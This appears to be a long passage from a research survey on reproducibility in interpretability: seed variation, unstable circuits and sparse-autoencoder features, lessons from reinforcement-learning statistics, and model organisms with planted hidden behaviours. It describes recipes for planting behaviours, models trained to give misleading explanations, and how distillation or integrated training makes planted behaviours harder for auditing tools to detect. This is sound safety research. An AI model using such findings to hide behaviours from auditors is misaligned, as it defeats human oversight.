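Some differences are also too rare to show up in a few seeds. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A study with 20 agents would have had about a 4% chance of including such an agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched the data for anything unusual, so some oddities were to be expected. But they tested each preference in 1,000 mazes, so this one is unlikely to be a measurement error.

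### Do different seeds produce different mechanisms?

Agents trained from different seeds can behave alike but work differently inside. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, on the task of working out who receives something in a sentence. It looked for the smallest set of heads that reliably carried the answer by replacing the heads' activations with those from another prompt. In five models that differed only in their training seed, the smallest set had two heads. In GPT-2 small, which has the same architecture, it had three.

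The circuit was the same size across seeds, but its size differed in the most widely studied model of this type. In another language model, the circuit went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training, so circuit size can depend on the checkpoint even when it doesn't depend on the seed.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) also found that "1-back" heads, which attend to the previous token, developed similarly across seeds in four sizes of Pythia model. But *Position* cites a study in which the heads most responsible for distinguishing the senses of a word were in different layers depending on the seed. A type of component may therefore recur more reliably than its location. Some random choices matter little, such as the order of the training data in one family of model organisms.

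### Circuits from resampled data

Even with a fixed network, a circuit search can return a different circuit when the inputs change. For each connection in the network, the search estimates how much the output would change if that connection carried the value it has on an altered prompt. It then averages these effects over many prompts and keeps the most important connections.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this search on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three standard language tasks. They used the Jaccard index to measure how similar two circuits were, dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. They also measured how often a circuit's output differed from the full model's.

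| How the prompts changed | Mean Jaccard index | Outputs that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn again from the same dataset, with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two equally large circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. Bootstrapping, which draws again from the same dataset, is meant to imitate collecting new data, yet actual new data gave much more stable circuits. The bootstrap figure may therefore exaggerate how unstable these circuits are. The paraphrasing figure is not quite comparable with the others because it covers only two of the three tasks.

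The search settings could matter more than the prompts. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on one Llama model, using the task of completing a sentence with a year later than the one already mentioned. Six of the combinations produced circuits that matched the full model's output about 80% of the time, but two of these circuits, one with ten connections and one with 28, shared only three connections. The searches differed in whether they summed scores or took their median, and in whether they replaced a connection's value with one from an altered prompt or with an average.

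On the task of identifying who receives something, the lowest Jaccard index was even smaller, at 0.071. But every circuit for that task disagreed with the full model at least 69% of the time, so this instability is much less worrying than it would be among circuits that worked.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They did not retrain the networks, so passing this test would not show that the circuit exists in a network trained with a different seed.

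A search can use many random steps and still give stable results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) used 1,000 random deletions in each search and ran the search 40 times for each of 100 types of image. The mean overlap between runs was 0.973, on the same 0-to-1 scale as the Jaccard index. This shows that 1,000 deletions were enough to make the results consistent, but not that the circuits were correct, since a search that always returned the same wrong circuit would score 1.

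Controls also need repeating. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared the effect of disabling selected attention heads with that of disabling randomly chosen ones, at first using one random draw per condition. Eight more draws for each model showed that a surprisingly large control effect in Pythia 1B was mostly due to which heads had been drawn. The paper recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect, but considers one enough when the effect is small. That seems too lenient, because a single draw can also produce a small effect by chance.

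### Sparse autoencoders that learn different features

Training an SAE involves a random seed separate from the model's. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and received the same data in the same order, so only their initial weights differed.

The researchers matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the directions that an SAE reads from the activations and once with the directions it writes back. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared, and in larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

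Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest feature in the SAE it was compared with responded to fragments of words.

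Earlier results had suggested more consistency across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to two seeds, and other work had found that SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and of an older type. In their own tests, the older type was more consistent than the newer TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, and smaller SAEs were more consistent than larger ones.

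Paulo and Belrose also describe a case where the seed may have been a confounder. Another team had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs. The collection's makers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it had started from the same random seed. Some of the apparent agreement between layers could therefore come from the shared starting point rather than from the language model.

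In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each feature. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Many had a match in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group had a match in almost none. The higher figure doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a looser definition of a match, which compared only decoder directions.

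Deleting the features that recur across seeds damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable features, which fire less often. Explanations of unstable features were more likely to involve spelling or punctuation. As a group, though, the unstable features from different SAEs covered much the same region of the activations, so two SAEs can capture the same information but divide it into different features.

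An investigator who finds a feature for, say, flattery in one SAE should check whether it also appears in SAEs trained with different seeds before concluding that flattery is one of the network's basic units. A feature that doesn't recur may still help predict what the model does, but another SAE might have split the same information differently.

### Features that look interpretable by chance

The choice of example passages can determine which features seem easy to understand. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this for automated interpretability scores, which rate how well a language model's explanation of a feature predicts its activity. They changed one part of the process at a time and calculated the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that the same features score well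 each time, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is mostly noise. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Predicting strength on each token | Picking passages that activate the feature | Fuzzing | Checking that only one concept activates the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| The source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
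| The language model that wrote the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| The wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Drawing new passages from the same text changed most rankings more than replacing the model that wrote the explanations. For three of the four scores, the ten best features from one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best from another. Average scores were steadier, so a paper can report a reproducible average and then illustrate it with "highly interpretable" features that ranked at the top by chance.

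A score can also legitimately change with the text source, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found similar instability between two general collections of web text, which feature specialisation is less likely to explain.

Here the investigator is a language model that makes one short judgement at a time. Investigators that plan and run their own experiments have more opportunities to diverge from one run to the next, as happened in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*.

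### How reinforcement learning faced the same problem

Reinforcement learning researchers had this debate several years earlier. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

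That p-value shouldn't be taken too literally. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will produce large differences by chance. But a researcher who trains only five agents gets one such group without knowing whether it is lucky. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Henderson and colleagues also noted that some researchers reported only the best of several runs, which favours whichever method gets more attempts.

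In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured the problem on a larger scale. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. They drew small groups from these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The usual summary, the median score across games, varied so much that it took roughly 50 to 100 runs to estimate it precisely.

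Few researchers can do that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, the stratified bootstrap and the performance profile, which work better with a handful.

The interquartile mean pools the scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 12, the ordinary mean is 1.85 because of the 12, while the interquartile mean is 0.45. The median also resists extreme scores, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without affecting it.

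The stratified bootstrap gives a confidence interval for such a summary. The researcher resamples each game's runs with replacement, keeping the number of runs the same, then recalculates the summary over all games. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. With ten runs per game, these intervals were about as reliable as they should be, but with three runs they were too narrow.

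A performance profile plots, for every possible score, the share of runs that beat it. The curves of two algorithms can cross, which shows differences that a single average would hide.

Agarwal and colleagues then re-examined published comparisons. On Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun, they estimated how likely each algorithm was to beat the one it had supposedly improved on. The probability was only 50–70% for many of the claimed improvements and 40–50% for one.

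Interpretability researchers have adopted these practices only in part. Confidence intervals and bootstraps are now fairly easy to find, but they often cover only variation in the inputs. Méloux and colleagues write that researchers seldom report any measure of uncertainty for circuits. More studies now repeat the training of an SAE, partly because an SAE takes far less computing power to train than the language model it describes. Studies that repeat the agent's own training usually use small models or only two or three runs. Few researchers seem to report interquartile means over training runs.

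The interquartile mean makes comparisons of typical performance more reliable by discarding the extremes, but in safety research the extremes may matter most. It would exclude the one agent in 512 with an unusual goal. A researcher who wants to know how badly a method can fail should also report the worst runs.

### When one model is enough

Someone who studies a deployed model can reasonably object to all this. Millions of people may use that particular network, and it doesn't matter to them whether another seed would have produced a different one. Retraining it may also be impossible. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) studied VPT, a Minecraft-playing agent trained on 70,000 hours of video and then for over 230,000 hours of game time. The researchers did not need a second VPT to discover that, when they made a villager in brown clothes stand still under green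 leaves, the agent apparently mistook the villager for a tree and punched it to death in roughly 30% of episodes.

The objection holds for claims about the network itself, such as that it contains a certain feature, fails in a certain situation or changes its behaviour after a certain edit. It also holds for claims that something is possible, since one example is enough. Mendi and Bent, for example, reported a single training run with an altered reward, in which the model learned to miss far fewer moments when it should have spoken and still reasoned in writing before every decision. They presented this as proof that such a model can exist, not as the expected result of that reward.

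Variation between seeds can undermine claims about what a training method usually produces, as well as claims about other models, including the next version of the same product. If a company retrains its model, a safety check based on the old model's internals may no longer apply, even if the training procedure is identical.

Studying one model also leaves the other three sources of randomness in place. When Jucys and colleagues gave VPT enough logs to build a crafting table, it picked them up, dropped them and went to look for trees. This happened on the first attempt, before they had started recording, and they had to run more than 500 further episodes to see it again. In most of those episodes, the agent used the logs and carried on with its task. VPT chooses its actions partly at random, so the same network can act differently in the same situation. *Let's Play Again* (2019) proposed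 the term "seeded model" for a single trained agent, so that researchers could study variation in its play separately from variation in training. Testing a claim about one deployed model may therefore take hundreds of episodes, even though it requires only that model.

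## Language models with a planted behaviour

Making a model organism, a model with a deliberately planted behaviour, and scoring a tool on it usually takes five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour with a trigger and a reaction, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to war.
2. Write or adapt training data that shows the behaviour, usually with another language model's help.
3. Fine-tune an existing chat model on that data.
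4. Check that the reaction appears when triggered and rarely otherwise.
5. Run the interpretability tool, ask an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour to describe it from the output, and have a judge compare the description with the truth.

If the fine-tuning in the third step leaves traces in the model that ordinary training would not, a tool can succeed by detecting them.

### Traces of narrow training

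In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found such marks even when the model was reading text unrelated to the planted behaviour. They ran 10,000 samples of general text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens. For each position j they calculated

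δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning),

where h is the activations. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one passage, so δ is mainly a constant shift that fine-tuning added everywhere.

They read the shift in two ways. First, they turned it into tokens with the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope, which inserts the shift into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words and records which word the model produces next. Second, they steered the model by adding a scaled copy of the shift to its activations while it wrote. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began "Triple the risk to make returns?"

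The tests covered 33 organisms built from seven models. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, some played Taboo, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. An investigator with these readouts did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as investigators who could only chat with the models. It did over 30 times better at identifying specific details, but the ratio is that high only because the chat-only investigators almost never found any.

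This is a large gain from a simple tool, but it depends on how the organisms were made. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a constant shift towards that subject reduces the training error. Consistent with this explanation, removing the shift made models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, although it sometimes stopped the model from fully learning the behaviour. A model that learned an unwanted behaviour during broad training probably has no such constant shift, so the tool would reveal little about it.

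Narrow training can also leave traces in what a model writes. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal research note, examined *AuditBench* organisms trained on synthetic documents about a fictional AI system. The system or its fictional developer came up in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. Such leaks help an investigator who has no access to the internals, so they can make an interpretability tool seem less useful than it is, while traces in the activations can make it seem more useful. However, these figures come from the Qwen versions of the organisms, and an *AuditBench* author replied that the project's core results all used Llama versions.

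### One behaviour, seven recipes

If tools succeed by detecting traces of the training, their scores should change when the training changes but the behaviour stays the same. Szablewski and colleagues tested this in two small base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes (such as that the oven should be at 450°F), favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts.

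Their recipes used three training methods, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data:

- fine-tuning on example conversations that show the behaviour;
- fine-tuning on synthetic documents, such as news articles, that express it indirectly;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one, here the one with the behaviour, more likely relative to the other.

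The first six recipes start from a finished chat model. The seventh, integrated DPO, starts from an earlier checkpoint of OLMo and repeats the DPO stage of its original training, with the behaviour added to less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs. This is closer to how a model might develop an odd behaviour by accident.

Three behaviours, seven recipes and two base models give 42 organisms. Two further orderings of the cake data add 14, and five more submarine models trained on regenerated data bring the total to 61.

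A behaviour may be easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, whatever the training recipe. To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all versions of a behaviour had similar quirk expression rates (the share of responses to triggering prompts that contain the reaction). On 435 new prompts, nearly all versions came within six percentage points of the integrated one. The reaction appeared in only 0.14% of responses to unrelated prompts, on average. They also checked whether an investigator could guess the behaviour from ordinary responses alone. Guessing was too easy for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so they left that recipe out of the main submarine results.

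The matching is good but not perfect. A six-point margin is small relative to the rates of the submarine models, which mentioned submarines in roughly 75–80% of triggered responses, but large relative to those of the OLMo models that favoured Italian food, which ranged from 9.2% to 14.5%. The rate also measures only how often a behaviour appears, so two models with equal rates could still differ in how strongly they express it.

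Equalising the models' behaviour also increased the differences in their training. One Italian-food model was trained on 256 examples, half of them unrelated, while its counterpart without unrelated data was trained on 2,560 at a tenth of the learning rate. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of each recipe's method, data and settings.

### How much the recipe mattered

The submarine models based on OLMo show how much results can differ between recipes. Each logit lens score below is the total probability that the lens gave to submarine-related tokens when applied to the difference between an organism and an earlier checkpoint.

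| Recipe | Quirk expression rate | Logit lens, second-last layer | Logit lens, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations alone | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

In the last layer, the highest logit lens score among the models was 20 times the lowest. The strength of the behaviour doesn't explain this gap, because the model that mentioned submarines most often had the lowest score. One layer earlier, the model with the highest last-layer score had the lowest score. A researcher who tested the logit lens on one model at one layer could have reported anything from almost complete failure to clear success.

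Integrated DPO produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering across nearly every behaviour and both base models. The logit lens was an exception, since it recovered the Italian-food preference in OLMo best from the integrated version. The other recipes had no consistent order, so researchers can't simply correct for an "easy" recipe. Szablewski and colleagues also found that, at matched expression rates, submarine organisms trained on new data written by a language model were generally harder to interpret than those trained on adapted human-preference data.

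Distillation had the largest effect. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". The teachers were the organisms from the seven recipes, plus a model that had only been instructed to show the behaviour. Each teacher answered prompts related to its behaviour, and the researchers fine-tuned a clean copy of the other base model on the answers. This produced 96 students, covering three behaviours, two base models and eight kinds of teacher, each with and without unrelated data.

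Activation oracles led to a correct description 16.3% of the time for students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained organisms, even though the researchers had matched each student's expression rate to its teacher's. Students of DPO teachers were the hardest to interpret, at 5.6%. The rate was 21.7% for students whose teachers had trained on documents and 28.9% for those whose teachers had trained on conversations.

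Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original fine-tuning data has an unnatural style, which students avoid because they learn only from a teacher's ordinary-sounding responses. Another possible explanation is that the behaviour appears in fewer of the students' training examples. The conversation recipe used examples that showed the behaviour, but the researchers did not filter the teachers' answers, and an Italian-food teacher shows its preference in only about one answer in eight. Training students only on answers that contain the behaviour would help to separate the two explanations. Distillation doesn't always hide a behaviour, since students of the instructed models were among the easiest to interpret. However, some of these students showed the behaviour in unrelated responses, which makes it easier to find.

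### Does unrelated data hide the behaviour?

The two studies disagree about whether unrelated training data makes organisms harder to interpret. According to Szablewski and colleagues, Minder and colleagues found that it reliably did, even with only one unrelated example for every ten about the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts in their own recipes. Across eight comparisons of OLMo models, unrelated data substantially lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two cases, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Logit lens scores tended to support the earlier finding, but many were too low to distinguish from noise.

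Matching may explain part of the disagreement. Minder and colleagues noticed that unrelated data can weaken the behaviour, which leaves less to find. Comparing models with equal expression rates removes that part of the effect. But the studies also used different tools, and matching changed the training settings, as with the two Italian-food models. In addition, about 36% of one dataset that Szablewski and colleagues used for mixing were duplicates. Showing which of these differences matters would require an experiment that varied only the amount of unrelated data, with and without matching.

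Unrelated data can also leave traces of its own. For their medical organisms, Wang and colleagues compared six pairs of recipes with and without general chat data. In every pair, the chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. One chat dataset contained many formatted lists, and one group of organisms then used bullet points in 11.1% of its solutions to maths problems, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Adding chat data had no offsetting benefit, because the activations of these organisms already had almost no readable traces without it.

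Szablewski and colleagues trained the OLMo cake models with three orderings of the training data per recipe, and scores varied much less between orderings than between recipes. However, the tools rarely found the cake behaviour, and scores near zero have little room to vary. All runs of a recipe also started from the same weights, so this is a narrower test than retraining an agent from scratch with a new seed.

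### Damage to the model

A recipe can also make a behaviour harder to find by damaging the model. Wang and colleagues proposed checking every organism against the model it came from on several measures:

| What a good organism should do | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Show the behaviour only when triggered | Rate on triggering prompts, and on similar prompts without the trigger |
| Keep its general knowledge | MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
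| Still hold a good conversation | MT-Bench, where a language model grades the responses |
| Reason in a natural way | Whether a judge can tell its maths reasoning from the original model's (50% is ideal) |
| Have natural activations | Share of tokens in Minder and colleagues' readout that relate to the behaviour (0% is ideal) |

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 80 of the *Pando* models, all with rules about buying cars. The released models reached 85.7% of the original model's chat score, but only 46.7% on the reasoning scale, where 100% means that the judge can't distinguish their reasoning from the original model's. They then retrained each model on the same rule with DPO, until it followed the rule at least 95% of the time. The retrained models scored about 94% and 88% on the two measures. Both sets of models follow their rules reliably, so checking only the planted behaviour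 would have missed the damage to the released models.

Then they ran nine investigators on both versions of every model. Seven had a tool or an extra prompt, and two were baselines with neither. They tested whether larger gains on the four measures of ability and naturalness went with larger gains in recovering the rule. They did for the logit lens, where a gain in knowledge one standard deviation above average went with a gain in accuracy about a third of a standard deviation above average. The figure for chat quality was the same. The relationship was also statistically significant for a method that traces circuits, but leaving out a single organism could make that result disappear. The other tools showed no reliable relationship.

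One organism suggests how damage might interfere with the logit lens. Its rule usually rejected BMWs and accepted Toyotas. In the released version, the tokens for the two brands had middling ranks in the readout, whatever the decision. After retraining, the BMW token rose to an average rank of 8 when the model rejected a BMW and disappeared when it accepted one. The investigator found the brand in one of five runs with the released model and four of five with the retrained one. The recovered rules that included the brand were 74–77% accurate, compared with 56% for those that used only the price. Wang and colleagues picked this organism as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often retraining improves the readout.

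The evidence for damage elsewhere is more mixed. Arcadia Alignment reported that most of the model organisms it tested had less consistent preferences and followed instructions less well than their base models. One *AuditBench* model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. An *AuditBench* author replied that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, in a new chat format. Another commenter noted that knowledge scores had barely fallen, and that a model trained to be poetic or humorous can be expected to follow instructions less precisely. Some of what looks like damage may therefore be the planted behaviour itself. The *Pando* results are stronger evidence of a problem for interpretability research, because they link general ability to a tool's score.

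### Simple rules and capable models

Without the retrained models, the data would have been misleading, because among the 80 released models, those with better general abilities seemed easier to interpret with every tool. Even when Wang and colleagues compared only rules of the same depth, meaning decision trees with the same number of levels, the investigators' accuracy correlated with knowledge and chat quality, at 0.26 to 0.42.

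One of those investigators had no tool. It saw only ten cars and the model's decisions about them, all of which followed the rule, so the model's chat quality can't have affected it. Yet the correlation was as strong as for the other investigators. This is a negative control, a check for an effect where none is possible. If a correlation appears anyway, something else must be influencing both variables.

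Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the complexity of the rules. The *Pando* trees have randomly chosen outcomes, so both sides of a branch sometimes give the same answer. One tree with three levels reduces to "buy the car if it is used". They measured how simple each rule is by finding the best accuracy that any rule using only one attribute could achieve.

| Levels in the tree | Average accuracy of the best one-attribute rule | Trees that one attribute reproduces exactly |
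|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 82.8% | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 20 |

Half of the two-level trees were effectively one-level rules, so comparing trees of equal depth did not hold complexity fixed. Within each depth, every method recovered simpler rules more easily (correlations of 0.46 to 0.78). Models with simpler rules also kept more of their knowledge (correlation of 0.36) and chat quality (0.34), presumably because learning a simpler rule requires less change to the network.

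Partial correlation removes the contribution of a third variable. If C is the model's ability, S the investigator's success and K the simplicity of the rule, it is

r(C,S given K) = [r(C,S) − r(C,K) · r(S,K)] / √([1 − r(C,K)²] · [1 − r(S,K)²]).

The product in the numerator is roughly the correlation that simplicity would create between ability and success if ability had no effect. For chat quality and the investigator without a tool, this product is 0.34 × 0.76, or about 0.26. Simplicity alone could therefore produce a correlation as large as some of those observed. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for simplicity, the correlations shrank towards zero, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

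Adjusting for complexity is right here because complexity is a confounder, not a mediator. The makers fixed each rule before training began, so neither the model's abilities nor the investigator's success could have influenced it. The single-attribute measure is crude, since two rules with the same score can differ in complexity. A small correlation that remains after adjustment would therefore be weak evidence that ability matters.

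### What the same-rule comparison leaves open

The comparison between released and retrained models holds each rule fixed. Suppose a tool's success on version v of organism i is

Sᵢᵥ = aᵢ + b · Cᵢᵥ + eᵢᵥ,

where aᵢ covers everything fixed about the rule, C is the model's ability, b is the effect of ability, and e is everything else. Subtracting one version from the other gives

ΔSᵢ = b · ΔCᵢ + Δeᵢ.

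The fixed term aᵢ cancels, which is why Wang and colleagues consider their retraining result unaffected by complexity.

But the subtraction removes the effect of complexity only if that effect is the same in both versions, which is doubtful. The released models lost 10% of their chat score with one-level trees and 20% with four-level trees, while the retrained ones lost 5% and 8%. Retraining thus repaired more damage when the rule was more complicated. It could also have changed the tool's success by different amounts for simple and complicated rules. For instance, if the logit lens already recovers a simple rule perfectly, retraining can't improve its score. The regression controlled for the depth of the tree, but not for the differences within each depth that caused the earlier problem.

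The investigator without a tool is less useful as a check here because it saw the same ten decisions for both versions, so its accuracy could change only by chance. Changes in the models' abilities explained only about 1% of the variation in its results. The tools that received new information from the retrained models are a better check. Most of them also showed no relationship with changes in ability, which suggests that complexity did not distort every comparison, though it could still have affected the logit lens.

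The retraining also varied. Wang and colleagues used their default settings for all 20 one-level rules but only seven of the 20 four-level rules, and the other 13 needed settings tuned to the individual model. Every pair also compares ordinary fine-tuning with DPO, and DPO may make rules more readable for some reason unrelated to general ability. A cleaner test would train both versions with DPO, then damage the general ability of one without changing how well it follows the rule.

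Random variation adds to the uncertainty. In one example, five runs of the same tool on the same organism produced rules with accuracies between 47% and 87%. Wang and colleagues ran every investigator five times and discarded the best and worst results, which reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. The four measures together predicted the logit lens's improvement, but none did so on its own after correction for multiple tests.

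Wang and colleagues' second analysis has a clearer confounder, the training method. Among 19 OLMo organisms from the lottery study, the logit lens worked better on models with more knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and better chat quality (0.61). But models trained with DPO outranked the others on all three measures. The training method could have affected both ability and readability, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it accounts for most of the relationship. The readings were also very faint. In the submarine models, the total probability of submarine-related tokens was 0.0009 in the best organism's readout and 0.0002 in the worst's.

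This analysis applied the logit lens to each organism by itself. When a reference model was subtracted, the submarine model trained only on conversations had the clearest reading in the last layer. Whether the investigator has a reference model can therefore change which recipe looks easiest to interpret.

### Do the results transfer?

Planted behaviours give researchers a known right answer. Researchers can also plant the same behaviour in dozens of models and vary one part of the training at a time, which is how these studies found the problems with earlier ones.

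How much realism matters depends on the purpose of the study. *on model organisms 1* (2026) distinguishes studies of production models, of the effects of a particular intervention, and of models with a particular property. An artificial organism is the right subject for testing whether fine-tuning on false documents leaves a trace in the activations. Its artificial features matter when it stands in for a commercial model, as in a test of whether a tool would find secret loyalties in one. Arcadia Alignment distinguishes realism from severity, which is how strongly an organism shows a behaviour, and suggests that severe organisms suit tests of safety measures against near-worst cases.

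Zhong and colleagues defend planted rules on the grounds that a tool that fails on them is unlikely to work on natural ones. This assumes that planting a behaviour makes it easier to find. The traces that Minder and colleagues found support the assumption for some ways of planting a behaviour, but the damage to the *Pando* models suggests that other ways make it harder for some tools to find. The defence therefore works only for model organisms whose makers have checked for both traces and damage.

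These tests can also be too favourable when the method has access to a reference model. Szablewski and colleagues obtained their strongest results by subtracting the activations of an earlier model, which isolates what the fine-tuning changed. In the last layer of the submarine models, the highest logit lens score was 0.687 with this subtraction and about 0.00001 without it. A company could compare its product with an earlier checkpoint, but the difference would include everything else the model had learned in between.

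Averaging an organism's weights with those of the original model can partly repair the damage. Wang and colleagues did this using W = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(organism). With q at 0.8, one medical model showed its planted age bias about as often as before. At lower values, its medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too weak to count as planted. Averaging makes an organism behave more like a normal model, but it doesn't make the origin of the planted behaviour any more natural.

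Integrated training and distillation address the origin of the behaviour more directly, and Szablewski and colleagues recommend them as harder tests, though harder tests are not necessarily more realistic. Their models have about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, and neither they nor Wang and colleagues ran the tools on a behaviour that nobody had planted. If activation oracles find 41% of behaviours in one set of organisms and 16% in another, the rate for a naturally trained model could be close to either figure or far from both.

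## Comparisons against investigators who lack the tool

Activation oracles led to correct descriptions of 41% of the behaviours that Szablewski and colleagues planted directly. That figure doesn't show how many of those behaviours an investigator would have found without the oracle, by questioning the model or reading its answers. A comparison with investigators who lack the tool is distorted if those who have it also get more or better answers from the model, because those answers raise their success whether or not the tool works. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder.

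Wang and colleagues found evidence that an audit's success can depend largely on what the model openly writes. For each of their medical models, they measured how often its written reasoning used the planted bias when it gave the biased answer. The more often it did, the better an auditor without access to the internals identified the bias (a correlation of 0.79). On the models whose reasoning used the bias most often, an auditor with a useless interpretability tool would also have scored well.

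### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues' bound limits how far a tool's output W can improve an ideal investigator's accuracy in predicting the model's decision Y on a new input X. For someone who already has the model's earlier answers D and any explanation V, the gain is at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W adds about Y.

The proof starts with an ideal investigator who assigns probability p to "yes". This investigator guesses the more likely answer and is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. If the tool's output changes p to p′, the chance of being right rises by at most |p′ − p|, so the average gain can't exceed the average change in probability. By Pinsker's inequality, that average change is at most the square root of half the information gained.

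Suppose an investigator can only toss a coin, and a tool raises the chance of a correct guess to 55%. The tool has supplied about 0.005 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), for which the bound limits the gain to 5 points, the same as the actual gain. Now suppose the investigator already thinks "yes" is 70% likely, and the tool moves this to 60% or 80% with equal probability. The tool has supplied more information, about 0.024 nats, and the bound rises to 11 points, but the actual gain is zero because the best guess is "yes" either way. The bound can therefore show that a tool is useless for prediction, but not that it is useful.

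Nobody can calculate I directly for a real language model, so researchers have to measure the gain by comparing two investigators who have the same answers and explanations, only one of whom also has the tool.

### Models that explain, stay silent or mislead

In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues varied how much a model's output reveals about the reasons for its decisions. They trained a third of their 720 models to follow each decision with the true reasons for it, another third to give reasons from a different rule that shared no attributes with the true one, and the rest to give only the decision.

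Every investigator saw the same ten decisions and at most one other source of information. To ask a model for its reasons, the researchers started its reply with its actual decision and the word "because" and let it continue. The table shows the accuracy of the recovered rules on new cases.

| What the investigator had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
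|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
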